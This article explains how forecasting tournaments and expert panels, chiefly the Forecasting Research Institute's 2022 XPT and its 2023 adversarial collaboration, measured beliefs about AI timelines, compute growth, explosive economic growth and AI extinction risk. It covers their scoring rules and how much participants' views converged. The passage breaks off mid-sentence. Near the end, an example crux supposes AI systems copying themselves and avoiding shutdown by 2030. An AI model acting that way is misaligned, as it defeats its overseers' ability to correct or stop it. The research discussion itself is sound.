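# Superforecaster and Expert Panel Forecasts of AI-Driven Acceleration

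## How forecasting tournaments and expert panels measure beliefs about AI progress

Forecasting tournaments and expert panels both record people's beliefs about the future in a form that can be checked against later events. In a tournament, participants estimate the probabilities of events or the values of quantities, and the organisers score these estimates once the outcomes are known. In an expert panel, specialists answer similar questions, often in repeated surveys. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has used both methods to collect forecasts about artificial intelligence. It has asked how capable AI systems will become, whether they will speed up the research that produces their successors, and how these developments would affect economic growth.

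FRI usually compares superforecasters with domain experts. Superforecasters are people whose past forecasts ranked among the most accurate in large tournaments. FRI invites domain experts for their knowledge of the subject, regardless of their forecasting record. The two groups have often disagreed about AI, so it matters that superforecasters earned their records mostly on short-run geopolitical questions.

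### Where superforecasters come from

Tetlock made his name with *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists and found that they had trouble beating even simple statistical models. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) caution that he had promised the experts anonymity and given them no contest to win, so he was measuring ordinary performance, not the best people can do.

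From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, funded and ran a forecasting contest called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), in which five university-based teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won every year. Its volunteers forecast more than 500 events. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) describes how, at the end of each year, the project picked out the top 2% of them, called them superforecasters and put them together in elite teams.

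The scores of the top 2% did not slide back towards the average the following year, as they should have if those forecasters had just been lucky. Skill also showed up early among ordinary participants. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after only 25 questions had closed and followed them through the rest of a set of 199. The two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart for two years.

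Besides ACE, researchers now also recruit superforecasters from Good Judgment Open, a public platform where forecasters build track records. The label "superforecaster" is therefore slightly looser in some later studies than it was in 2012.

ForecastBench, an FRI project that compares human and AI forecasters, has an index on which 100 means perfect foresight and 50 means answering "50%" to every question. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the typical superforecaster's score as 68.9, compared with 62.8 for an ordinary person and 68.8 for the best specialised AI forecasters. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, so the comparison with AI relies on a statistical adjustment. Superforecasters have a real advantage over the public, but their score is still closer to that of someone who always answers "50%" than to perfect foresight.

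ACE's questions included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between January and April 2012 and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek debt within two months. In the set that Mellers and colleagues analysed, questions stayed open for an average of 109 days and a maximum of 418. A superforecaster's record is therefore mostly evidence of how well they forecast politics and economics less than about a year ahead, and includes almost nothing about technology in 2040.

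Skill at forecasting politics plausibly carries over to AI in part, since Mellers and colleagues found that reasoning ability and open-mindedness went with accuracy. But knowledge of politics predicted accuracy about as well as intelligence did (a correlation of 0.22 for each), and it is not much help in judging a machine-learning result. Forecasting over longer horizons is a separate problem. FRI reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on risks out to 2100 were all close to zero.

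### Scoring a probability

ACE's organisers used the Brier score to grade forecasts like "70% likely", which no single outcome can prove wrong. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each possible answer and what happened (1 if that answer came true, 0 if it did not). A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2.

Suppose the question is whether an AI system will pass some test by December. Maria says 80% and Tom says 60%. If a system passes, Maria scores (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.2)² = 0.08, while Tom scores (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32. Maria wins. If no system passes, she scores 1.28 and Tom 0.72, and her confidence has cost her. (Some authors count only one of the two squares, which halves every score, so numbers from different papers need checking before anyone compares them.)

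The squaring matters more than it may seem to. Suppose Maria privately believes 70%. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.42. Reporting 100% would give her 0.60 on average and reporting 50% would give her 0.50, both worse. In general, someone who believes *p* and reports *r* expects a score of

2(*r* − *p*)² + 2*p*(1 − *p*).

She cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only if she reports exactly what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property "strictly proper".

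If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring, forecasters would have an incentive to exaggerate. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for answering honestly and only 0.30 for saying the event is certain.

The Brier score has limits. A prize that goes only to the top few can bring exaggeration back, since a bold forecast raises the chance of finishing first even as it worsens the expected score. A single question is also weak evidence of skill. An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so a well-judged forecast will sometimes score very badly. It takes dozens of resolved questions to tell skill from luck, which makes long-run forecasts of AI hard to evaluate.

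### Medians and means

Studies rarely report individuals. They report a group's central answer, and on AI questions the choice of average can change that answer enormously.

Suppose five people forecast how many times more computing power the largest AI training run will use in ten years, and they answer 10, 30, 100, 1,000 and 1,000,000. The median, or middle answer, is 100. The mean is about 200,000, which nobody in the group believes, and it comes almost entirely from one person's answer. If that person changes the answer to ten million, the mean rises to about two million and the median stays at 100.

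This is why most of the studies report medians. In FRI's 2022 tournament, the median forecast was also more accurate than individual forecasters, by roughly one standard deviation. But a median doesn't show how forecasters disagree. If the fifth person's forecast moved from a million to 2,000, the group's views would have changed in an important way, but the median would stay the same. A median can also fall between two clusters of forecasts, at a value that hardly any forecaster believes.

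"Median" can also describe a single person's forecast. Forecasters often give a range for a quantity by stating the value they think it has a 5% chance of falling below, then the value for a 25% chance, and so on up to 95%. The 50% value is that person's own median. A published "median forecast" is typically the middle person's 50% value, and it doesn't show how wide that person's range was. Someone whose median date for a breakthrough is 2045 may still give it a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2032.

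### Questions that nobody can settle yet

Ordinary scoring compares forecasts with outcomes, but some of the most important questions about AI will not have answers for decades. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, name slow feedback as a main reason standard tournaments work poorly for such questions. A forecaster who will not learn her score until 2100 has little reason to work hard on the forecast.

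Reciprocal scoring is one way around this. The organiser splits skilled forecasters into groups that cannot talk to each other and rewards each person for predicting another group's median forecast. The argument that this encourages accuracy rather than groupthink is that a forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully and report what they find can best match them by doing the same.

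In June 2021, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (*Reciprocal Scoring*, 2021) tested reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for matching a panel of superforecasters. They randomly divided 1,284 people recruited online into three groups and asked all of them ten questions about quantities such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices at the end of the month. One group could win prizes under reciprocal scoring, another for accuracy measured by Brier score, and a control group by lottery. On the main measure, where lower is better, the Brier group (−0.53) and the reciprocal group (−0.52) were practically tied, and both beat the control group (−0.34). On a second measure, which used each person's full range, reciprocal scoring did somewhat worse than Brier scoring.

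This is encouraging, but those questions all resolved within a month. The method is meant for questions that take decades to resolve, and nobody has been able to test it on those.

A second study by the same researchers shows that reciprocal scoring, which rewards agreement, cannot penalise an error that both groups make. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how various policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83). They also shared a baseline that was far too low. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and the actual count was nearly three times that by the end of September.

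Reciprocal scoring can also lead people to report views other than their own. A forecaster who thinks the other group is biased, or who knows something that group doesn't, earns more by leaving that out of the forecast. Of the 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%. Participants may also be lazy or collude, risks that organisers can reduce with anonymity and large teams. FRI used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that participants could also earn money there for good arguments and for correct forecasts of nearer events.

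The other way around the problem is to use a panel-judged question, which resolves according to what a later panel says. This is useful when there is no instrument to measure the outcome. For example, nothing directly measures whether "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work) has arrived, but one can ask a group of specialists in 2035. The drawback is that forecasters have to predict the panel as well as AI progress, including who will sit on the panel, how they will read the wording, and whether their standards will have risen along with the technology. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys begun in 2025, includes questions of this kind, and one of them has led to a dispute.

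In an extreme case, one XPT question depends on a single person's judgment. It asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. His answer would do little to show which group understands AI better, because both forecasts would score well or both would score badly. Their Brier scores would be 0.0002 and 0.0162 if the answer is no, both close to perfect, and 1.96 and 1.66 if it is yes, both very poor.

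### From better AI to faster growth

AI-driven acceleration can mean faster AI progress or faster economic growth, and one can happen without the other. Forecasting it involves several questions. Will AI systems improve enough to do much of the work of AI research? If so, will that research move faster and produce better systems sooner, which can then do still more of the research? And will the improved systems raise output across the economy?

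Each link has its own measure. The usual measure for better AI is a benchmark score, which is the share of a fixed set of problems that a system gets right. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to forecast, but their problems are well-defined and have known answers, unlike most of the problems in a research job.

Time horizon bears more directly on automated research. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a system completes at a stated success rate. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Its 80% horizon will be shorter, and may be more relevant to someone deciding whether to hand over a job. Even a long horizon shows only that a system could do certain tasks, not how much faster a laboratory would move as a result. If AI makes half of a project's work ten times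 faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the project takes 55% of the time it used to, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

Forecasters measure the pace of AI progress itself by the growth of effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If developers use four times as much computing power and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit, effective compute grows twelvefold. A forecaster can expect AI to write nearly all the code at AI companies and still expect effective compute to grow at its old rate, because experiments need chips, and chips need factories and electricity.

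The last measure is growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. Because growth compounds, small differences in the annual rate matter a lot. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% a year and in under three years at 30%. Faster AI progress does not translate directly into growth, because firms have to reorganise to use it and much of what people pay for involves physical work, a licence or another person.

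So two people can agree completely about the technology and still make very different forecasts. In the made-up example below, each percentage assumes that the previous link held.

| Link | Measure | Maria | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems become much more capable | Benchmark score | 90% | 90% |
| They can do most AI research | Time horizon | 80% | 50% |
| AI progress becomes several times faster | Effective compute | 70% | 30% |
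| Economic growth becomes several times faster | GDP growth | 50% | 20% |
| All four | | 25% | 3% |

Maria and Tom would give the same answer in a survey about benchmarks, but a survey about growth would make her look like an enthusiast and him like a sceptic.

Every figure below the first row is a conditional forecast, which assumes that some other event has happened. Such forecasts are easy to misread. Karger and colleagues give the example of a mask mandate. A government is most likely to impose one when an epidemic is bad, so a forecaster may predict more deaths given a mandate even if she is sure that mandates save lives. Similarly, a forecaster asked about growth in a world where AI has advanced rapidly by 2030 will consider everything else that is probably true of that world, including enormous investment in data centres. The difference between that forecast and her forecast for a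 world of slow AI progress is therefore not a clean estimate of what the AI itself would add.

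## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: what it asked about AI and growth

FRI ran the XPT from June to October 2022, which produced the first AI timelines that superforecasters had given with prizes at stake. Participants also forecast nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and most of the AI questions were about risk or scores on particular tests. The handful that bear on acceleration cover the arrival of advanced AI, the computing power that goes into it, and the chance of a year of extraordinary economic growth.

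### How the tournament worked

The XPT had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. Some accounts reverse those two numbers, including *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, by Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), and FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. There can't have been only 80 superforecasters, because Hadshar also reports that 88 of them answered the question on extinction.

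The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wanted two groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future", as it put it in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The experts included specialists in AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate, and people who study existential risk in general. So on an AI question, "domain experts" means only the AI specialists, while "all experts" includes people who know a great deal about pathogens but perhaps not much about machine learning.

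Over four stages, participants made private forecasts, then joined teams, argued with their teammates and revised their numbers. Each team also wrote a "rationale" for each question, summarising its members' arguments. These rationales are among the tournament's most useful documents because they show the reasoning behind the forecasts.

Besides offering prizes for good arguments and for nearer-term forecasts, FRI used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. According to Hadshar, the score depended on those predictions. Participants therefore didn't have to misreport their beliefs to match the crowd, but their own forecasts for 2100 earned nothing directly. Hadshar calls the long-run forecasts "incentivized", which is true only in the loose sense that thinking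 hard about a question probably helps with both tasks.

The tournament had 59 questions, though the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later counted 172, presumably by treating each date as a separate question. FRI assigned each participant at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more, so most questions got answers from only some participants.

### When advanced AI would arrive

FRI asked about this in two ways. The first was to ask when the "first unified AI system" to meet four criteria would be "trained, tested, and publicly known of". The system would have to:

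- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, a conversation in which the judge tries hard to expose the machine;
- answer questions very competently across diverse fields;
- do very well on interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

In the other question, FRI asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists. The table below gives the final medians that Hadshar reports, with the number of respondents in brackets. The last row is the growth question.

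| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of first system meeting the four criteria | 2060 (32–34) | 2046 (23–24) | 2046 (9) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% (27–32) | 3% (12–15) | 9% (5) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% (27–32) | 45.5% (12–15) | 46% (5) |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% (27–32) | 85% (12–15) | 87% (5) |
| World output at least once exceeds its previous peak by over 15%, by 2100 | 2.75% (34) | 16.9% (10) | 25% (5) |

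The dates in the first row are much less certain than they look. Participants also gave 5% and 95% values, and the medians of those were 2035 and 2120 for superforecasters and 2029 and 2100 for AI domain experts. These ranges overlap from 2035 to 2100, so typical members of the two groups could disagree about 2046 and 2060 while agreeing that almost any year in the overlap was possible.

The four criteria make the first question concrete, but they also make the forecasts harder to interpret. One team pointed out that probably nobody was trying to build a system with exactly these four skills, so the criteria might not be met until a far better system happened to have them all. Another worried that researchers might lose interest in *Montezuma's Revenge* and pick a different game. A late date could therefore reflect doubts about AI or just doubts that anyone would run the test.

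Team members mainly argued about which period of history to extrapolate from. Those who forecast early dates looked at the language models of the previous year or two, while those who forecast late dates looked at about 75 years of AI research and its many failed predictions. In the rationales that Hadshar quotes, some participants thought that larger models trained on more data would be enough, while others expected AGI to need a breakthrough whose timing nobody could predict. One of the odder arguments for a low forecast was that we might live in a simulation whose operators would not let us build AGI.

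Forecasts on the Bostrom question varied very widely around the median of 20.5%. One team defended forecasts of 55% by 2030 and 100% by 2050 in its rationale, while another defended a figure close to zero for 2030 and between 15% and 40% for 2050.

Forecasts also varied with who was asked. When the XPT closed, the median date on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was 2028 for a set of criteria weaker than FRI's and 2040 for a stronger set. The XPT superforecasters gave 2060 for FRI's criteria, 20 years later than the Metaculus median for the harder test.

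Neither question is directly about acceleration. Someone could expect AGI in 2046 after decades of steady progress, or in 2060 after a slow start and sudden, rapid progress in the late 2050s. The questions about inputs are a better guide to the pace of progress.

### Computing power, chips and algorithms

Three of the XPT questions correspond closely to the parts of effective compute: how much developers spend on a training run, how much computing a dollar buys, and how much algorithms improve. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* converts the superforecasters' medians into doubling times. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these questions, and too few AI domain experts answered to analyze their forecasts separately.

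FRI asked how much developers would have "spent on compute in the largest AI experiment" by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* puts the experts' median at $60 million, though about a third of those experts specialised in something other than AI or general existential risk. The superforecasters' median for 2050 was only about $300 million, which implies that spending would double every 8.4 years from 2024.

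That forecast implies that training costs would almost stop growing. Estimates of their past growth varied, but Hadshar cites a doubling time of about six months from the more recent analysis. The teams that expected low spending said that costs had been stuck around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that developers were running out of text to train on. Many forecasters applied a modest multiplier to the cost of a current project. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, soon exceeded the 2024 figure, with a training cost of $63 million according to a leaked estimate cited by Astral Codex Ten.

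FRI asked for "the lowest price, in 2021 US dollars, of 1 GFLOPS" on a widely used processor. One GFLOPS is a billion calculations per second. The superforecasters' answers imply that this price would halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050.

To measure progress in algorithms, FRI asked by what factor "training efficiency on ImageNet classification" would have improved since AlexNet by the end of 2024 and by the end of 2030. AlexNet is an image-recognition program from 2012, and ImageNet is the collection of labelled photographs its designers tested it on. The superforecasters expected efficiency to double every 1.6 years (about 19 months), slightly slower than the 16 months one team calculated from past data.

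Multiplying these together gives a rough forecast of effective compute that nobody in the tournament made explicitly. Spending grows by a factor of 1.09 a year, computing per dollar by 1.18 and algorithmic efficiency by 1.54, and

1.09 × 1.18 × 1.54 ≈ 2.0.

So effective compute would double every year, with better algorithms accounting for nearly two-thirds of the growth on a logarithmic scale. This estimate is probably too high. Sorting photographs is a narrow task on which progress may come more easily than on general intelligence, and the algorithm forecasts stop at 2030. Without counting better algorithms, the computing power used in the largest training run would double only about every two years and nine months.

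If AI were accelerating progress, these numbers would show growth speeding up, because AI systems would be designing better chips and algorithms, or earning so much money that developers could afford enormous experiments. The superforecasters' medians for spending and algorithms imply slower growth than in the past. A few participants disagreed. One forecast astronomical spending because AI might set off an economic explosion, after which a project could cost practically any amount.

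These input forecasts also help show where the superforecasters' scepticism comes from. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a model of when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the computing power required from biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs, and then projected when higher spending and better chips and algorithms would make such training possible. Her own inputs gave a probability of about 46% by 2050. Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into the same model and got about 20% by 2050 and 35% by 2070.

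But when FRI asked superforecasters directly, in a survey after the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%. A second model, from the research group Epoch, gives 53% by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs. Part of the gap arises because FRI's survey defined transformative AI by a burst of economic growth. Superforecasters would probably also have rejected Cotra's estimate of the computing power required. Still, pessimism about chips and budgets can't easily explain a tenfold difference, since the model already includes it. Much of their doubt must be about whether enough computing power would produce transformative AI at all, or whether such AI would make the economy grow that fast.

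### A year of very high growth

The growth question was whether, in any year up to 2100, global real GDP would "exceed 115% of the highest GDP reported in any full prior year". FRI asked for a probability, so there is no median date.

Growth counts only if it takes world output above its earlier peak. If a war cut output from 100 to 80 and it then recovered to 95, growth in the recovery year would be about 19%, but the answer would still be no. The threshold is also very high. At 15% a year the world economy would double in five years, compared with more than twenty at the roughly 3% of recent decades.

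The superforecasters' median was 2.75%. The median across all experts was 19%, slightly above the figure in the table, which covers only experts who also took the later survey. The five AI domain experts in that group gave 25%.

A forecaster could give a low answer here and still expect growth to accelerate a good deal. Someone who expects AI to raise world growth to 10% a year, more than three times its usual rate, and hold it there for decades would answer close to zero. The superforecasters' answer of 2.75% means they thought an explosion very unlikely, but they may still have expected growth to rise. The question also doesn't mention AI, so something else could in principle cause a yes, although it is hard to think of a likely cause.

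FRI also asked about slower-moving economic effects, including labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US GDP from software and information services. Those questions might have captured expectations of growth between business as usual and 15%, though less directly than a question about 5% or 10% growth would have.

Many more people answered the growth question when FRI repeated it in a survey after the tournament. The median was 3% among 78 superforecasters, 10% among 58 experts of all kinds and 5% among 23 AI domain experts. The superforecasters' figure had hardly changed since the tournament, but the AI domain experts' figure had fallen from 25%, which was based on only five people.

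In the same survey, FRI asked for the probability of transformative AI by 2070, which it defined in the same terms as the growth question. The median answers were 3.75% for superforecasters, 16% for all experts and 15% for AI domain experts. Each is higher than the same group's answer to the growth question for 2100, even though anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. If every respondent had given 2100 at least as high a probability as 2070, the medians would have come out in that order too, so at least some people contradicted themselves. Perhaps they pictured a world in which such growth seemed natural when they read "transformative AI", but thought of historical growth rates when asked only about GDP. The AI domain experts' probability of explosive growth was 5%, 15% or 25%, depending on how FRI asked and who answered.

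### Agreement about arrival, disagreement about consequences

The XPT is best known for its forecasts of human extinction, which FRI defined as the population falling below 5,000. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI domain experts. Superforecasters still rated AI a bigger extinction risk than nuclear war, which they put at 0.074%. Their forecast for AI extinction was low even though they thought advanced AI was likely, with a 74.8% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, not far below the domain experts' 87%.

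Those gaps are easier to compare as odds, because two probabilities near the top of the scale can't differ by a factor of eight. On AGI by 2100, the superforecasters' odds were about 3 to 1 in favour and the domain experts' were 6.7 to 1, a ratio of 2.2. On extinction, they were about 1 to 262 and 1 to 32, a ratio of 8. On explosive growth, using the tournament answers, they were 1 to 35 and 1 to 3, a ratio of nearly 12.

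The growth comparison is fragile, for the reasons above. With the later survey's 3% and 5%, the ratio drops below 2, and the groups no longer look further apart on growth than on AGI. The extinction comparison uses forecasts from 88 superforecasters and 29 domain experts, and the later survey also supports it. In that survey, FRI asked participants for the probability of human extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI had arisen by 2070. If the groups had disagreed mainly about timing, this assumption should have brought their forecasts close together. The superforecasters' median was 1% and the domain experts' was 6%. The same people's tournament forecasts of extinction from AI had been 0.225% and 2%, so the gap narrowed only from ninefold to sixfold.

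The tournament report, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, similarly notes little or no difference between the groups' forecasts on three questions about AI benchmark scores in 2030. It concludes that the superforecasters' doubts did not come mainly from expecting another "AI winter." One interpretation is that people who agreed on the scores disagreed about whether high scores indicated general intelligence or systems tuned to narrow tasks.

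The two groups also disagreed about timing. The domain experts' probability of AGI by 2050 was more than double the superforecasters', and their median dates for the four-criteria system were 14 years apart. The gap in probability nearly closed by the end of the century. A superforecaster who gave the median answers thought AGI would probably arrive within the lifetime of today's children, but would almost certainly not produce even one year of 15% growth. FRI's questions could not reveal the reasoning behind this combination of views.

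### Who answered, and when

Five people supplied the AI domain experts' forecasts on the Bostrom question, so the 9%, 46% and 87% figures are best read as the views of those individuals. Even if FRI had drawn them at random from a large population of AI specialists, there would be a one in sixteen chance (2 × ½⁵) that all five answers fell on the same side of that population's median, leaving it outside their range.

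The experts were also not a random sample. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most, wrote an account of it that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. As far as he could tell, FRI had chosen experts who had a respectable publication related to one of the catastrophic risks, and he thought he knew as much about AI risk as any he met. He saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants, so this is weak evidence about the whole group. If he is right, though, many of the "AI experts" were experts on the dangers of AI. People tend to enter that field because they already think the technology will be powerful, which would push their forecasts towards early dates and large effects whether or not they were better informed.

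Superforecasters' better reciprocal scores, which measured how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, may not show that they were better at forecasting AI. FRI found that participants with the best reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of AI risk, and that superforecasters scored better than experts. In the top fifth of each group, the median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for domain experts, of whom there were only five. Hadshar reports that the two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well, and that superforecasters gained their advantage by predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other.

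McCluskey also thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over the 59 questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, including how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. That is close to the central question about AI-driven acceleration, but the tournament had no question about superintelligence.

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. McCluskey recalls that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he had little evidence to change their minds. He would have had much more a few months later, but it isn't obvious that ChatGPT would have changed their growth forecasts. FRI ran its later survey from November 2022 to February 2023, so many respondents had probably seen ChatGPT, and the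 superforecasters' median on growth was still only 3%. When FRI went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most kept their forecasts.

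## Whether discussion narrowed the gap: the tournament's debates and the 2023 adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the XPT partly to see whether forecasters who disagreed could change each other's minds, and it rewarded arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that superforecasters and AI domain experts did not persuade each other much about AI. The groups' final forecasts of AI-caused extinction differed by a factor of eight. For AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, a wider category, the median probabilities were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for domain experts.

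The experts and superforecasters were much closer on nearer events. For the first AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts' median forecast was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035.

Participants and readers offered several explanations for the lack of movement. Damien Laird, who took part, remembered comments and chat messages tailing off as the tournament went on. Peter McCluskey had spent so long on LessWrong, a forum where many users worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten some smart people thought recent advances were hype, and he wasn't ready to argue the point. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants were meeting the arguments about AI extinction for the first time, and doubted that they could absorb them in a couple of months while discussing a dozen other questions. If limited engagement was the problem,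 more and better discussion should have narrowed the gap.

The incentives were also weak where the groups disagreed most, since a participant could earn a good reciprocal score on the questions about 2100 without deciding which group was right. Neither group had a clear reason to defer to the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

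Or perhaps the groups started from such different assumptions about how the world changes that an argument one group found strong seemed weak to the other. FRI designed its next study to find out what caused the disagreement, including whether limited engagement was to blame. The results pointed more towards different starting assumptions.

### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together, often with a neutral umpire. Each side has to describe the other's position fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. FRI ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. It had 22 participants, 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned".

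FRI picked both groups for their opinions. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT, and had impressed FRI or other participants with their reasoning. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers knowledgeable about AI, all of whom FRI expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. FRI found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the study, and then through a wider search. Several had strong forecasting records. The gap between these groups therefore doesn't indicate the gap between typical superforecasters and typical experts, which is much smaller.

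The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls and ran an online forum, where they stepped in a few times when the discussion turned combative.

As extra preparation, FRI asked the sceptics to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on how AI could transform the world, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. So if superforecasters had been unconcerned in 2022 only because they hadn't heard the arguments properly, this study had a good chance of changing their minds.

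The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI counted extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. These were the forecasts:

| | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end | Range, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4%–55% |
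| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001%–2% |

After two months, the most worried sceptic was still below the least worried member of the concerned group.

How much the gap narrowed depends on the measure. The distance between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points. The ratio of the concerned group's odds to the sceptics' fell from about 330 to about 210, a reduction of only 8% on a logarithmic scale. The second measure is better here because a rise from 0.1% to 1% is a large change in a forecast, even though it is less than one percentage point.

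Even this narrowing had little to do with persuasion. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited how policymakers and the public were responding to AI in the months after GPT-4 came out. One better understood how often other species had died out after humans arose, another shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover", and the last gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs and one corrected a typing error.

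### Did they understand each other?

At the end, FRI asked everyone for the best three arguments on each side and found that each group's account of its own arguments mostly matched its opponents' account of them. Both groups said the sceptics thought that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for danger was mostly theoretical. They also agreed that the concerned group thought AI was improving fast, that nobody knew how to make an advanced system reliably do what people want (the "alignment" problem), and that competition would make developers careless.

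A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on the group's own list, that survival needs many things to go right. The omission matters because this argument reverses the sceptics' favourite one, that extinction is improbable because it needs many unlikely steps. If survival needs many successes, a single failure is enough to cause extinction. The sceptics could list their opponents' reasons without necessarily seeing the problem from that starting point, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarise it.

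The sceptics spent 80 hours on this one subject, with help from specialists, and their median moved by 0.02 percentage points, so too little engagement is now a poor explanation for the gap. The remaining disagreement came mostly from different starting assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with several theoretical steps.

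Another reader thought this showed the sceptics were right. He argued that an argument's failure to move intelligent people chosen for their forecasting records is strong evidence against it, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This has some merit, but the sceptics' arguments were not much more persuasive to the concerned group, and the superforecasters had earned their records on short-run questions. A third reader pointed out that anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. That would make the concerned side's arguments longer whether or not they were true.

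The study can't rule out weak incentives, because FRI paid participants by the hour and nobody will know the answer to the main question for decades.

### How to score a crux

Since the participants weren't going to agree about 2100, FRI also asked them to find cruxes, mostly events that would or wouldn't happen by 2030. An event can be important and still be a poor crux. For example, almost everyone would be alarmed if an AI system killed thousands of people, but a forecaster who is nearly certain that this won't happen by 2030 will learn almost nothing when it doesn't.

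Rosenberg and colleagues score a crux for one person by its "value of information", which is how much the answer would change her forecast, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. Suppose Maria puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. To use the numbers from their example, she thinks there is a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. If they do, she'll raise her forecast to 28%, and if they don't, she'll lower it to 15.7%. On average, then, the answer will move her by

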